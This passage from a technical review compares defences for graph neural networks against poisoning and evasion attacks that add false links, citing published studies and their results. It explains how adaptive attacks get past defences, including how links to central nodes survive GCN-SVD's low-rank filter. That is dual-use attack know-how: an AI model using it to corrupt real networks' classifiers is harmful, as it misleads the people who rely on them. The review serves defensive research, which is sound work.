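| Link prediction, Rule | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Outlier detection, Cora | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Outlier detection, Citeseer | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the citation networks, link prediction did worse than guessing for high-degree targets, because false links looked more normal than real ones. Outlier detection worked well for the same targets, because their neighbours now came from several classes. Link prediction still worked on Rule, which is denser.

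The number of false links matters more here than the target's degree. When the attacker added only one link, link prediction on Cora had an AUC of about 0.9 for both low-degree and high-degree targets.

Structack's links on the citation networks are more like these single links, so link prediction is the most promising part of EDoG against them. Outlier detection would probably be a poor choice, as its AUC for single links at low-degree targets was 0.29 on Cora and 0.09 on Citeseer. EDoG would usually leave outlier detection out anyway, because the nodes Structack joins have so few links. On Polblogs, some nodes receive several false links, which could support one another.

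### An adaptive attack, evasion and random links

Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how EDoG worked. The attacker scored all possible links on the clean graph and then chose false links only from the least suspicious quarter. In most cases, this restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half.

The test shows that an attacker who avoids suspicious links does less damage, but it does not measure how many of the new links EDoG would have caught. Xu and colleagues noted that adding the links changes the scores. This attacker also did not deliberately try to add links that would support one another.

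EDoG's threat model is evasion, with an attacker who knows a GCN's weights and alters the graph after training. EDoG's own models learn from the altered graph, but the tests measured how well it ranked links and did not show how accurate a GCN would be if it trained after the defender removed suspicious links.

*FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) examined how much accuracy a perfect detector could recover after poisoning. Metattack made 506 changes to Cora, 495 of which added links. As Zhu and colleagues deleted these links one by one and retrained the GCN, its accuracy rose back to about its original level.

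FocusedCleaner can use link prediction to find nodes that an attacker may have targeted, and then searches only the links at those nodes. It repeatedly deletes the link whose removal is expected to reduce the model's error most. Limiting a defence to deletions also helped an earlier method, GASOLINE. When GASOLINE could add links as well, it removed none of the false ones and the GCN was 62.3% accurate, compared with 74.1% when it could only delete links. Both FocusedCleaner and GASOLINE use labels, so neither relies on structure alone.

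EDoG may also be less suited to attacks that do not use the model. Xu and colleagues added random links and considered it an advantage that EDoG often treated them as normal. But random links can also lower accuracy, so a defender may want to catch them. On their scale, 50% means that random links look no more suspicious than genuine ones, and lower figures mean that they look more suspicious. With 16 random links in Citeseer, EDoG scored 45% and Katz similarity scored 9%.

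### KCES: scoring a link by the effect of removing it

A more recent method asks how much the whole graph would change without a particular link. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, proposed KCES, which works as follows:

1. Combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, as in a GCN layer without weights. Scale each resulting row, xᵢ, to length 1.
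2. Sort the rows into clusters and use the cluster numbers as stand-in labels, y.
3. Build a table H that records how similar the rows are, where Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.
4. Calculate the graph's complexity, 2yᵀH⁻¹y / N, where N is the number of nodes.
5. For each link, recalculate the complexity without it. The size of the change is the link's score.
6. Delete the links with the highest scores and train a GNN on the rest.

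Complexity is high when similar rows have different labels. For example, two nodes with labels 1 and −1 have a complexity of 4.5 if xᵢ·xⱼ is 0.2. If a false link makes their rows more alike and raises xᵢ·xⱼ to 0.8, complexity rises to 11.0. Removing the link would undo this change, so the link gets a high score.

KCES uses features but does not need true labels to score links. However, Jia and colleagues used labelled validation nodes to decide what share of links to delete, trying values from 10% to 90%.

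Polblogs may be an exception. If each blog's only feature is its own identity, its row after the first step is a weighted list of itself and its neighbours. The similarity of two rows then depends largely on how many neighbours the blogs share, which would make KCES structure-aware on this graph.

The next table shows accuracy after an attacker changed 25% of the links.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, Metattack | Cora, random changes | Polblogs, Metattack | Polblogs, random changes |
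|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 53.1 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 75.3 | 77.4 | – | – |
| GCN-SVD | 61.9 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| KCES | 83.0 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 89.5 |

Against Metattack on Cora, KCES brought accuracy almost back to the 83.7% of an undefended GCN on the clean graph. Its advantage was much smaller against random changes, which are closer to what an attacker can do without features or labels. It beat GCN-SVD there by only about a point on each graph. None of the tests used Structack.

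KCES is also fast, taking 6.4 seconds to clean the Pubmed graph and train the model, compared with more than two hours for Pro-GNN. Jia and colleagues expect KCES to help less on graphs where linked nodes often have different labels.

The support for deleting high-scoring links in KCES comes from experiments rather than theory. In those experiments, Metattack shifted scores upwards, and deleting the highest-scoring links worked better than deleting random or low-scoring ones. The main theoretical result for a single link gives an upper limit on a GNN's error after removing that link. This limit rises with the link's score, which, taken alone, would favour deleting low-scoring links. The score also ignores whether complexity goes up or down, so an important genuine link can score as highly as a harmful false one.

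### Sparsifying and coarsening a graph

Shrinking a large graph to speed up training can strengthen or weaken a defence. Sparsifying removes links, while coarsening merges groups of nodes into "supernodes". In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) tested both on poisoned graphs.

Two of the sparsifying methods use shared neighbours. Local Similarity keeps each node's links with the highest neighbourhood Jaccard scores, and SCAN ranks all links by a similar measure. Local Degree keeps links to each node's best-connected neighbours, and another method keeps links at random. Heavy Edge Matching, one of the coarsening methods, merges pairs of linked nodes.

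The table shows results on Pubmed after Metattack with a 5% budget. Sparsifying kept 32.5% of the links, and coarsening reduced the number of nodes to 32.5% of the original.

| Accuracy (%) | GCN | MedianGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full poisoned graph | 78.1 | 79.4 | 84.7 |
| Random links kept | 85.8 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Local Degree | 86.3 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Local Similarity | 79.8 | 78.1 | 84.6 |
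| SCAN | 64.2 | 67.0 | 84.7 |
| Heavy Edge Matching | 45.3 | 46.9 | 48.0 |

On Pubmed, keeping links by shared neighbours was worse than keeping them at random. SCAN lowered the GCN's accuracy by 14 points, whereas random selection restored it almost to its clean level of 86.2%. Pubmed is sparse, so many genuine links probably have low scores, and false links that support one another may have survived. On CS, a denser network of computer scientists, all four methods worked well against Metattack.

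Wu and colleagues said that sparsifying helps because it removes most false links. That cannot fully explain why random selection worked, because random selection also removes most genuine links and should leave the proportion of false ones about the same. Metattack's changes may depend on one another, so removing some could make the rest less harmful.

Sparsifying did not help against PGD on Pubmed, where the GCN scored between 81% and 82% with or without it. Wu and colleagues sparsified the graph only for training, so the model still used all the false links when it classified nodes. They found that PGD's links do as much damage when present only at classification as when present from the start, whereas Metattack's do harm mainly through training.

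GNNGuard lost almost no accuracy with any of the sparsifying methods, but it lost 37 points with Heavy Edge Matching, which coarsens the graph by merging nodes. Merging two nodes averages their features, and the supernode takes the most common label in the group. If a false link joined the nodes, GNNGuard can no longer remove it, but the mixed features remain. Coarsening merged more than 80% of the false links into supernodes in Pubmed but fewer than 30% in CS, where GNNGuard lost much less accuracy. An operator who needs to coarsen a graph should therefore remove suspicious links first.

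### Testing the whole graph

A defender can also test whether the graph as a whole has changed suspiciously, without identifying the false links. Hussain and colleagues did this for Structack by comparing each attacked graph with its clean version.

They compared the distributions of degrees and local clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. Before the attack on the seven-paper graph, paper 1's two neighbours are linked, so its coefficient is 1. After the attacker links paper 1 to paper 7, only one of its three pairs of neighbours is linked, so its coefficient falls to 1/3.

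They compared the two graphs on each measure using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest difference between the graphs in the share of nodes at or below any given value, then checks whether chance could easily explain it. They called an attack unnoticeable if neither measure changed significantly at the 5% level.

The highest rate of added links at which the most effective versions of Structack went unnoticed ranged from 0.2% to 1%, depending on the graph. The damage reported earlier came from a rate of 5%, which is 5 to 25 times as high.

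The degree test alone can explain these limits. For two graphs of n nodes, the gap becomes significant at about 1.36 × √(2/n). Suppose Structack adds k links between 2k nodes that each had one link. The share of nodes with one link then falls by 2k/n, so the attack becomes noticeable when k exceeds about 0.96 × √n. The next table compares this calculated limit with the results for the Structack versions that choose nodes by degree.

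| Graph | Highest unnoticed rate tested | Links added at that rate | Links added at the next rate tested | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1% | 36 | 91 | 44 |
| Cora | 0.75% | 38 | 50 | 48 |
| Cora-ML | 0.5% | 39 | 59 | 51 |
| Polblogs | 0.2% | 33 | 50 | 34 |
| Pubmed | 0.3% | 132 | 177 | 135 |

The calculated limit falls between the two tested numbers on every graph. Clustering would add little evidence in this case, because a node with one link has a clustering coefficient of 0 and usually still does after gaining a link to a distant node.

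Structack is easy to notice because it raises the degree of so many similar nodes at once. Random links went unnoticed at perturbation rates of up to 2.5% on the three smaller citation networks, and PGD went unnoticed at 5% or more on every graph except Pubmed. Hussain and colleagues suggested that an attacker could make Structack less noticeable by choosing nodes more carefully, though this might make it less effective.

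A bigger problem is that these tests need a clean copy of the graph. If nothing else has changed, anyone with such a copy can find every added link by comparing the links in the two graphs. In a real network, genuine users also add links, so the distributions can change even without an attack. Hussain and colleagues proposed using models of normal growth or data that records when each link appeared.

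If links are dated, an operator could apply shared-neighbour scores only to recent ones and avoid deleting old, genuine links. New members would still be at risk of losing genuine links, since they start with few links and few shared neighbours.

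## Limiting the influence of low-degree neighbours

Structack works partly because a GCN gives a low-degree neighbour more weight than a well-connected one. A defender can change those weights without identifying which links are false. A defender can also replace the weighted sum with a median, which limits how far any one neighbour can move the result.

### Giving every neighbour the same weight

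Plain averaging replaces the GCN's symmetric weighting, 1/√(dᵤd_w), with 1/dᵤ, so the degree of the neighbour w no longer matters.

Suppose a node has three genuine neighbours, each with a degree of 10 (all degrees here include self-links). An attacker then links the node to a fake account with no other links. The fake account has a degree of 2, and the node now has a degree of 5.

| Weight in the node's sum | Symmetric weighting | Plain averaging |
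|---|---|---|
| Fake account | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Each genuine neighbour | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| The node itself | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fake account's share of the total | 34% | 20% |

Averaging removes the fake account's advantage within a single layer but only part of it over two layers, because a low-degree node mixes in less of other nodes' data in the first layer and so passes on more of its own in the second. If the node shares no other neighbours with the nodes it is linked to, the fake account has 5.2 times as much influence as a genuine neighbour under symmetric weighting and 2.3 times as much under averaging.

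Averaging also makes nodes with few links more vulnerable to false neighbours. When the average includes the node itself, a false neighbour gets a weight of 1/3 at a node with one genuine neighbour, but only 1/22 at a node with twenty.

Averaging may achieve little against Structack, whose links tend to join two low-degree nodes. In the earlier example of two papers that each had one genuine link, the false neighbour's weight is 1/3 with or without averaging. Averaging raises only the weight of the genuine neighbour, which has degree 10, so the false neighbour's share of the total falls from 39% to 33%.

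Symmetric weighting and plain averaging both belong to a family of weightings described in *Tuning the Geometry of Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Each neighbour is weighted in proportion to 1/d^α, where d is its degree and α is adjustable. In the example above, the fake account's share is 50% with α = 1, 34% with α = 1/2 (symmetric weighting) and 20% with α = 0 (plain averaging). A negative α would give more weight to well-connected neighbours and lower the share further, to 11% with α = −1/2. But an attacker who knew this could link targets to hubs instead.

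### Tests of symmetric weighting and averaging

Hussain and colleagues analysed only symmetric weighting and left other forms to future work. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) had already compared the two forms of weighting under a different attack, in which the attacker adds nodes with invented features and links them to real ones. The greedy attack picks the features and links that most increase the model's error. In the heaviest test, the fake nodes made up 5% of the graph and had 10,000 links in total, almost twice as many as Cora originally had.

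| Accuracy (%) | Cora, symmetric | Cora, averaging | Citeseer, symmetric | Citeseer, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81 | 84 | 75 | 76 |
| Random fake nodes | 42 | 34 | 51 | 49 |
| Greedy attack | 15 | 11 | 16 | 2 |

Averaging did worse under both attacks, probably because each fake node had 60 to 75 links. Symmetric weighting discounts neighbours with that many links, while averaging counts them in full. The result is therefore weak evidence about how averaging would fare against Structack, whose false neighbours have few links.

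The same study also retrained the model after smaller attacks on 100 chosen nodes, with about ten links per fake node. Accuracy on those nodes fell to between 1% and 11%, whichever weighting the model used.

In one of these poisoning runs, on Citeseer with averaging, nodes with few links remained the most exposed. Accuracy fell from 78% to 2.5% for nodes with up to five links, from 83% to 42% for those with six to ten, and from 100% to 67% for those with 11 to 20. Nodes with more than 20 links lost no accuracy, although few of the 100 nodes can have had that many.

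More recent evidence comes from GraphSAGE, which usually averages data from a node's neighbours. Ngo and colleagues found it the most resilient of four undefended models on citation networks. Nettack poisoning caused errors on 48% of targeted nodes in GraphSAGE, averaged over budgets of one to five changes, compared with 53% to 57% in the other models. GraphSAGE also keeps each node's own data separate from its neighbours' data, so averaging may not fully explain its resilience.

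*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) shows the limits of that resilience. Poisoning with Metattack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora from 82% to 55%. Training GraphSAGE on a low-rank approximation of the links kept accuracy at 69%, so cleaning the graph mattered more than the choice of weighting.

Low-degree nodes are at a disadvantage even without an attacker. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, proved that the chance of misclassifying a node is at most 1/(1 + R), where R is the square of the model's expected margin in favour of the right label, divided by the variance of that margin. In models that average over neighbours, R tends to be larger when random walks from the node reach many different nodes. Two one-step walks from a node with two links end at the same neighbour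 half the time, but only a tenth of the time if the node has ten links.

Subramonian and colleagues found that high-degree nodes generally had lower errors than low-degree nodes, whether the network used averaging, symmetric weighting or learned weights. However, symmetric weighting could be slower than averaging to reduce errors on low-degree nodes during training.

### Taking the median of the neighbours

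Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, attributed the vulnerability of GCNs to the weighted sum itself. They trained a GCN and tested every possible single-link change at every node. Adding one link could change the prediction for 80% of nodes in Cora and 85% in Citeseer, while removing one could do so for only 14% in each. The prediction could be changed even for a node with 12 links whose surroundings all had the same label. This was an evasion test in which the attacker could choose the most damaging link, so a poisoning attacker who sees only the links would do less damage.

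They explained the result with the breakdown point, which in statistics is the smallest share of false values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. A weighted sum has the lowest possible breakdown point, because one extreme value is enough, whereas the median has the highest possible, one half. For each feature, their model, MedianGCN, takes the median of the node's own value and its neighbours' values, averaging the middle two if the number of values is even.

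Chen and colleagues also proposed a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

A node with two genuine neighbours has three genuine values, including its own. Its median can therefore withstand two false neighbours, but a third could move the median to any value. With ten genuine neighbours, the median can withstand ten false ones.

"Withstand" means only that the median stays within the range of the honest values. At a low-degree node, that range can be wide and the median can move far within it. In the next example, the first node's honest values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The second node's honest values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Each false neighbour has a value of 1.

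| | No false neighbour | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genuine neighbours, average | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Two genuine neighbours, median | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Ten genuine neighbours, average | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Ten genuine neighbours, median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The median protects the high-degree node completely, but at the low-degree node it moves further than the average does. It would do better there if the genuine values were closer together. For example, if a node has a value of 0.2 and its only genuine neighbour has a value of 0.3, the median and the average are both 0.25. One false neighbour then raises the median to 0.3 and the average to 0.5. On citation networks, Structack adds one false link per chosen node, so the median's usefulness depends largely on how similar each node is to its few genuine neighbours.

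### The Soft Median

An ordinary median ignores most of the neighbours' values. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) proposed a smoother alternative, the Soft Medoid, based on the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others. Computing the Soft Medoid requires the distance between every pair of neighbours, so it is slow for nodes with many neighbours.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced it with the Soft Median, which needs only each neighbour's distance to the median:

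1. Find the median of each feature among the neighbours and the node itself.
2. Measure the distance cᵥ between each node v's row of numbers and the row of medians.
3. Give v a weight proportional to exp(−cᵥ / (T√m)), where m is the number of features and T is a setting called the temperature.
4. Add up the rows using these weights.

At a very high temperature, the weights become equal and the result is an average. As the temperature approaches zero, only the row closest to the median receives weight. The breakdown point is still about one half at any finite temperature.

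In the ten-neighbour example, a temperature of 0.2 gives one false neighbour 0.4% of the total weight, compared with 8% in an unweighted average. At the node with two genuine neighbours, a false neighbour still gets 12%, compared with 25%.

The version for GNNs multiplies these weights by the ordinary link weights, which it also uses to find the median. With symmetric weighting, this would bring back the advantage of low-degree neighbours. Two fake accounts attached to the node with three genuine neighbours of degree 10 would outweigh those neighbours and the node itself by 0.58 to 0.55. Two false links could then break a median that would withstand three if every value counted equally.

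Geisler and colleagues instead used weights based on PageRank, which reflect how often random walks from one node end at another. These weights also include nodes more than one link away, so a low-degree node has more values to take a median of. They tested two such models, GDC and PPRGo, with and without the Soft Median, against an attack that changed 10% of the links in Cora-ML after training.

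| Accuracy (%) | No attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| GCN-SVD | 78.1 | 72.4 |
| GDC | 84.2 | 67.4 |
| GDC with Soft Median | 82.4 | 75.2 |
| PPRGo | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| PPRGo with Soft Median | 82.1 | 77.0 |

Adding the Soft Median to the PageRank weights raised accuracy under attack by 7 to 8 points. But the attacker had planned the changes against an undefended GCN, which is an easier test than an attack designed against the Soft Median.

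The Soft Median also works on very large graphs. On a network of 111 million papers, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to 30% when the attacker could change a number of links equal to a quarter of each target's degree.

Geisler and colleagues warned that a high breakdown point does not prove robustness. The breakdown point concerns infinitely large false values, whereas a real node's features have a limited range. A false neighbour can do harm with ordinary values if the genuine values are few or spread out.

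*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) addressed another weakness of robust aggregation, a systematic error in the combined value known as estimation bias. Ngo and colleagues tested its model, RUNG, on citation networks. Averaged over seven attacks, one change per target caused errors on 19% of targets, and five changes caused errors on 33%. For GNNGuard, which compares features, the figures were 5% and 18%.

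All these methods combine features and discount the values that differ from the rest. They are structure-aware only in that they limit the effect of any one link, wherever it lies in the graph. They do not use the pattern of links to judge whether a link is false.

### Accuracy at nodes with five links or fewer

Overall accuracy does not show whether a defence protects low-degree nodes. In *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on these nodes separately. After Metattack added false links equal to 25% of the original number, they trained several defended models, including their own, De2GNN.

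| Accuracy (%) | Cora, all nodes | Cora, five links or fewer | Citeseer, all nodes | Citeseer, five links or fewer | Pubmed, all nodes | Pubmed, five links or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.7 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 72.3 | 71.4 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| GCN-SVD | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| MedianGCN | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
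| De2GNN | 75.4 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD were 0.4 to 2.5 points less accurate at low-degree nodes than over all nodes, except for GCN-SVD on Pubmed. These differences understate the gap between low-degree nodes and the rest, because low-degree nodes make up most of each graph and are included in the overall figures. If 80% of the nodes had five links or fewer, the gap between them and the remaining 20% would be five times the difference above, or about 5 points for GCN-Jaccard on Cora and 12 for GCN-SVD on Citeseer.

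In the results of Fang and colleagues, defences seem to leave an existing disadvantage for low-degree nodes in place more often than they create one. This is a weaker claim than their own conclusion that defences help low-degree nodes less than high-degree ones. On Cora, GCN-Jaccard raised accuracy by 27.4 points at low-degree nodes and 26.6 points overall, slightly narrowing the gap that the attack had left in the undefended GCN. On Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard's gap was no wider after the attack than on the clean graph. GCN-SVD is an exception on Citeseer, where its gap was wider than the undefended GCN's.

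MedianGCN recovered 13 points on Cora but did worse than the undefended GCN on Pubmed, where its results also varied widely between runs. Its high breakdown point evidently did not guarantee protection against poisoning.

### Adding links for low-degree nodes

De2GNN tries to give low-degree nodes more neighbours as well as removing false ones:

1. Delete links between nodes whose features are too dissimilar, as GCN-Jaccard does.
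2. Train a GNN on the remaining graph and use it to predict every node's label.
3. For each node with five links or fewer and a sufficiently confident prediction, add links to the nodes that the model most confidently places in the same class.
4. Build a separate graph that ignores the original links and joins each node to those with the most similar features.
5. Train one GCN on each graph, and learn for each node how much to rely on either.

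On low-degree nodes, De2GNN beat the next-best defence by 3.6 points on Cora and by about 1 point on Citeseer and Pubmed. On the clean Cora graph, it was 1 point less accurate overall than an undefended GCN.

Fang and colleagues then left out one part at a time. Accuracy at low-degree nodes on Cora fell from 74.9% to 62.7% without the deletion step, to 71.8% without the added links, and to 74.8% without the feature-based graph. The deletion step, which compares features, therefore contributed the most to accuracy, and adding links contributed about 3 points.

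Like other feature-based defences, De2GNN is therefore weak on graphs like Polblogs and against false profiles. Adding links is also risky because a node that the model confidently misclassifies will gain several new neighbours from the wrong class.

*GraphDefense* (2019) addressed the same weakness by training a GCN on graphs that already contained adversarial changes. On Cora and Citeseer, this improved accuracy most at low-degree nodes. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* targets its help by checking whether a node's neighbours are also vulnerable. Structack tends to connect low-degree nodes to each other, so this check could flag the nodes Structack selects.

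### Choosing which nodes to label

A defender can also use degree before training, when deciding which nodes to label. Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) noticed in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* that a GCN classified nodes with many labelled neighbours more accurately. They tried two ways of choosing the labelled 10% of a graph. One takes the highest-degree nodes in each class. The other, GreedyCover, repeatedly picks the node with the most neighbours that still have few or no labelled neighbours of their own. This makes nodes with few links less likely to lack labelled neighbours.

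Compared with labelling randomly chosen nodes, GreedyCover often forced attackers to make two to four times as many changes to achieve the same success rate. Labelling more nodes at random did not reliably provide the same protection. GreedyCover also often improved other defences.

The method needs no features, but it requires knowledge that a defender may lack. Miller and colleagues balanced their choice of nodes by class, which requires knowing the labels in advance, and they chose the nodes before the attack, when the degrees were still correct. The attacks they tested were targeted, so the results may not apply to an attack like Structack that lowers accuracy across the graph.

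### What overall accuracy can hide

The 5-point fall in the GCN's overall accuracy on Cora came from an attack that gave false links to only about a fifth of the nodes. If all the additional errors were at those nodes, their accuracy would have fallen by about 24 points. The actual fall was probably smaller, because false data also spreads to their neighbours.

If the selected nodes make up a fifth of the total, a defence could raise overall accuracy by 2 points without helping them, because a gain of 2.5 points on the other nodes would be enough. Geisler and colleagues urged practitioners to consider whether a more robust model becomes less accurate for particular groups of users. Low-degree nodes may be new products, little-cited papers or people who have just joined a network.

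Tests of defences against Structack should therefore report accuracy separately for nodes that received a false link and for untouched nodes of similar original degree. Comparing the two would separate the damage from false links from the ordinary disadvantage of having few links.

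## Tests by attackers who do not know the defence and by attackers who do

Nearly all the defence results in the previous sections come from fixed attacks, which take no account of the defence. Researchers typically plan the false links against an undefended GCN, then train the defended model on the altered graph. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and plans the links to get past it.

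Both kinds of attack can show that a defence is weak, but neither can prove that it is strong. A model's robustness at a budget of Δ changes is its accuracy after the worst possible attack within that budget:

R(Δ) = the lowest accuracy(A′) over all tables of links A′ with at most Δ changes

For poisoning, accuracy(A′) is the accuracy of a model trained on A′. Researchers cannot try every A′, because there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ ways to add 253 links to Cora. Any single attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness, and even when it fails, a stronger attack that nobody has found may exist. If one attack leaves a model with 80% accuracy and another leaves it with 30%, its robustness is at most 30%.

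Attackers also differ in what they know about the data and the model. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker knows the links, features, training labels and model weights. A grey-box attacker knows all of these except the weights. A black-box attacker knows only the links and features, and Structack's attacker knows even less than that.

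### No direct tests against Structack

There appears to be no published test of any defence against Structack. Hussain and colleagues attacked only an undefended GCN, and the later defence studies described so far used other attacks.

Such a test would take little effort. Structack does not depend on the model, so researchers could poison a graph once and train every defence on it. A good result would show that a defence works against this particular way of choosing links, but it would be weak evidence that it works against an attacker who changed the method after learning of the defence.

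Metattack is the usual test of defences against untargeted poisoning, but its results are a poor substitute for tests by attackers who know the defence. Yoon and colleagues examined the links it changed in Citeseer, with a 5% budget and 10% of nodes labelled. On average, 177.5 of about 182 changes involved one labelled and one unlabelled node, and only 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes. They attributed this pattern to the attacker's stand-in model, which learns only from the labelled nodes.

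By contrast, if 10% of nodes have labels and Structack picks nodes without regard to labels, about 81% of the links it adds will join two unlabelled nodes. PGD's share is closer to this, at 68%. A defence that does well against Metattack may do so partly by limiting damage around labelled nodes, which would help less against Structack.

### Seven defences attacked with full knowledge

The main study of adaptive attacks on these defences is *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, which Felix Mujkanovic and three colleagues published in 2022. They surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They then sorted the defences by approach and picked seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category:

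- **Cleaning the graph before training:** GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD.
- **Learning a cleaned graph during training:** Pro-GNN.
- **Changing how the model trains:** GRAND, which randomly drops nodes' features.
- **Reweighting links by a rule:** GNNGuard.
- **Reweighting by uncertainty:** RobustGCN.
- **Robust aggregation:** GDC with the Soft Median.

They chose the defences before running any experiments, so they did not pick ones they already knew to be weak. They left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on deliberately attacked graphs. One reason was that a defender whose graph is already poisoned has no clean one to start from, and the extra training might reinforce the poisoning.

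The attackers knew the data, the model's weights and every detail of the defence. They carried out both poisoning and evasion attacks. The untargeted attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy and could change up to 15% of the links. The targeted attacks aimed to change predictions for chosen nodes. For these, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose 120 nodes per data split, with degrees from 1 to 25, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

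The tests used Citeseer and a graph the study calls Cora-ML, which has the same numbers of nodes and links as the graph Hussain and colleagues call Cora.

Two choices made the comparison fairer to the defences. Many defences did badly with their original settings, so the researchers looked for settings that made each one more robust without lowering its accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN the same way. They also compared the adaptive attacks with an unusually strong fixed attack. For untargeted attacks, this was whichever of several methods did the most damage to a GCN at each budget.

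A first working attack took about half an hour to develop against GCN-Jaccard and three days against GCN-SVD. Pro-GNN was harder to break, partly because false links planned against one training run often failed when the model was retrained from a different random starting point. Planning against several runs at once largely solved this problem, so some of Pro-GNN's apparent robustness had come from random variation between training runs.

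### Measuring robustness across budgets

A defence can look good at one budget and bad at another, so the study recorded the model's accuracy after the most damaging attack found at each budget in a range. The resulting curve starts at the accuracy on the clean graph and falls as the attacker makes more changes.

The researchers needed somewhere to stop, because accuracy keeps falling at budgets that no defender would tolerate. They chose the point at which the model does no better than one that ignores links completely. Beyond that point, throwing the links away would be the better defence. Their measure, the relative area under the curve, is

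RAUC = ∫ (c(b) − a) db, from b = 0 to b₀

where c(b) is accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of the model that ignores links, and b₀ is the budget at which c(b) falls to a. They rescale the result so that 0% matches the model that ignores links and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Suppose a model that ignores links is 60% accurate. A defended model starts at 84%, and a fixed attack lowers its accuracy in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 10%. The area between this line and the 60% level is ½ × 24 × 10, or 120. If an adaptive attack also lowers accuracy in a straight line but reaches 60% at a budget of 6%, the area is 72, which is 40% smaller. At a budget of 3%, the model would be 76.8% accurate after the fixed attack and 72% after the adaptive one. A 40% smaller area can therefore correspond to a difference of about 5 points in accuracy at a small budget.

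For targeted attacks, the study used the ordinary area under the curve, based on the share of targets still classified correctly. It needed no stopping point because attacks with the largest budgets changed the predictions for almost every target.

### How much robustness the defences lost

Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with fixed ones. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

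Against the strongest untargeted attacks, almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others roughly matched it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers reported. Results also depended on the graph. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML.

The comparison with the GCN may even overstate the robustness of the defences. Many researchers have developed attacks on GCNs over several years, so a GCN's measured robustness is probably close to its true value. The attacks designed for each defence came from one team, and a better attack could lower that defence's score further.

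In the same study, most untargeted attacks changed links at nodes of below-average degree, as Structack does, but the model then misclassified nodes of every degree at similar rates. In targeted attacks, the number of changes needed was roughly proportional to the target's degree. Low-degree nodes were therefore easier targets for an attacker limited to a fixed number of changes, but not for one whose budget grew with the target's degree.

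In a later test on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network, a version of GCN-Jaccard that uses cosine similarity somewhat resisted a fixed attack but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN against an adaptive one. This result comes from a single run.

### How links to central nodes get past GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD, the only one of the seven that relies purely on structure, did far worse than the others. In untargeted tests on Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% under poisoning with a 2.5% budget, or 126 changes, and to 9% under evasion with a 5% budget. The caption that gives these accuracies does not name the settings, so they are inferred from the matching figure for Citeseer, which shows poisoning first and evasion second.

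Random guessing among seven labels would be right about 14% of the time. The results of fixed attacks had not suggested that accuracy could fall this far.

A false link harms GCN-SVD only if it survives the low-rank filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that each strong pattern usually has large numbers for just a few nodes. A link to one of these nodes fits the patterns that the defence keeps. They estimated how much of a link between nodes i and j would survive as

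Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ) / 2

where Pᵢᵢ is the sum of the squares of node i's numbers in the patterns kept, with each pattern scaled to length 1. P is close to 1 for a node that the strong patterns describe well and close to 0 for one that they mostly ignore.

A simple example is a graph with two separate hubs, each linked to nine neighbours that have no other links. Four patterns describe this graph exactly. P is 1 for each hub and 1/9 for each neighbour. The next table shows what happens if an attacker adds one false link and the defence keeps the four strongest patterns of the new graph.

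| False link | Estimated weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two hubs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
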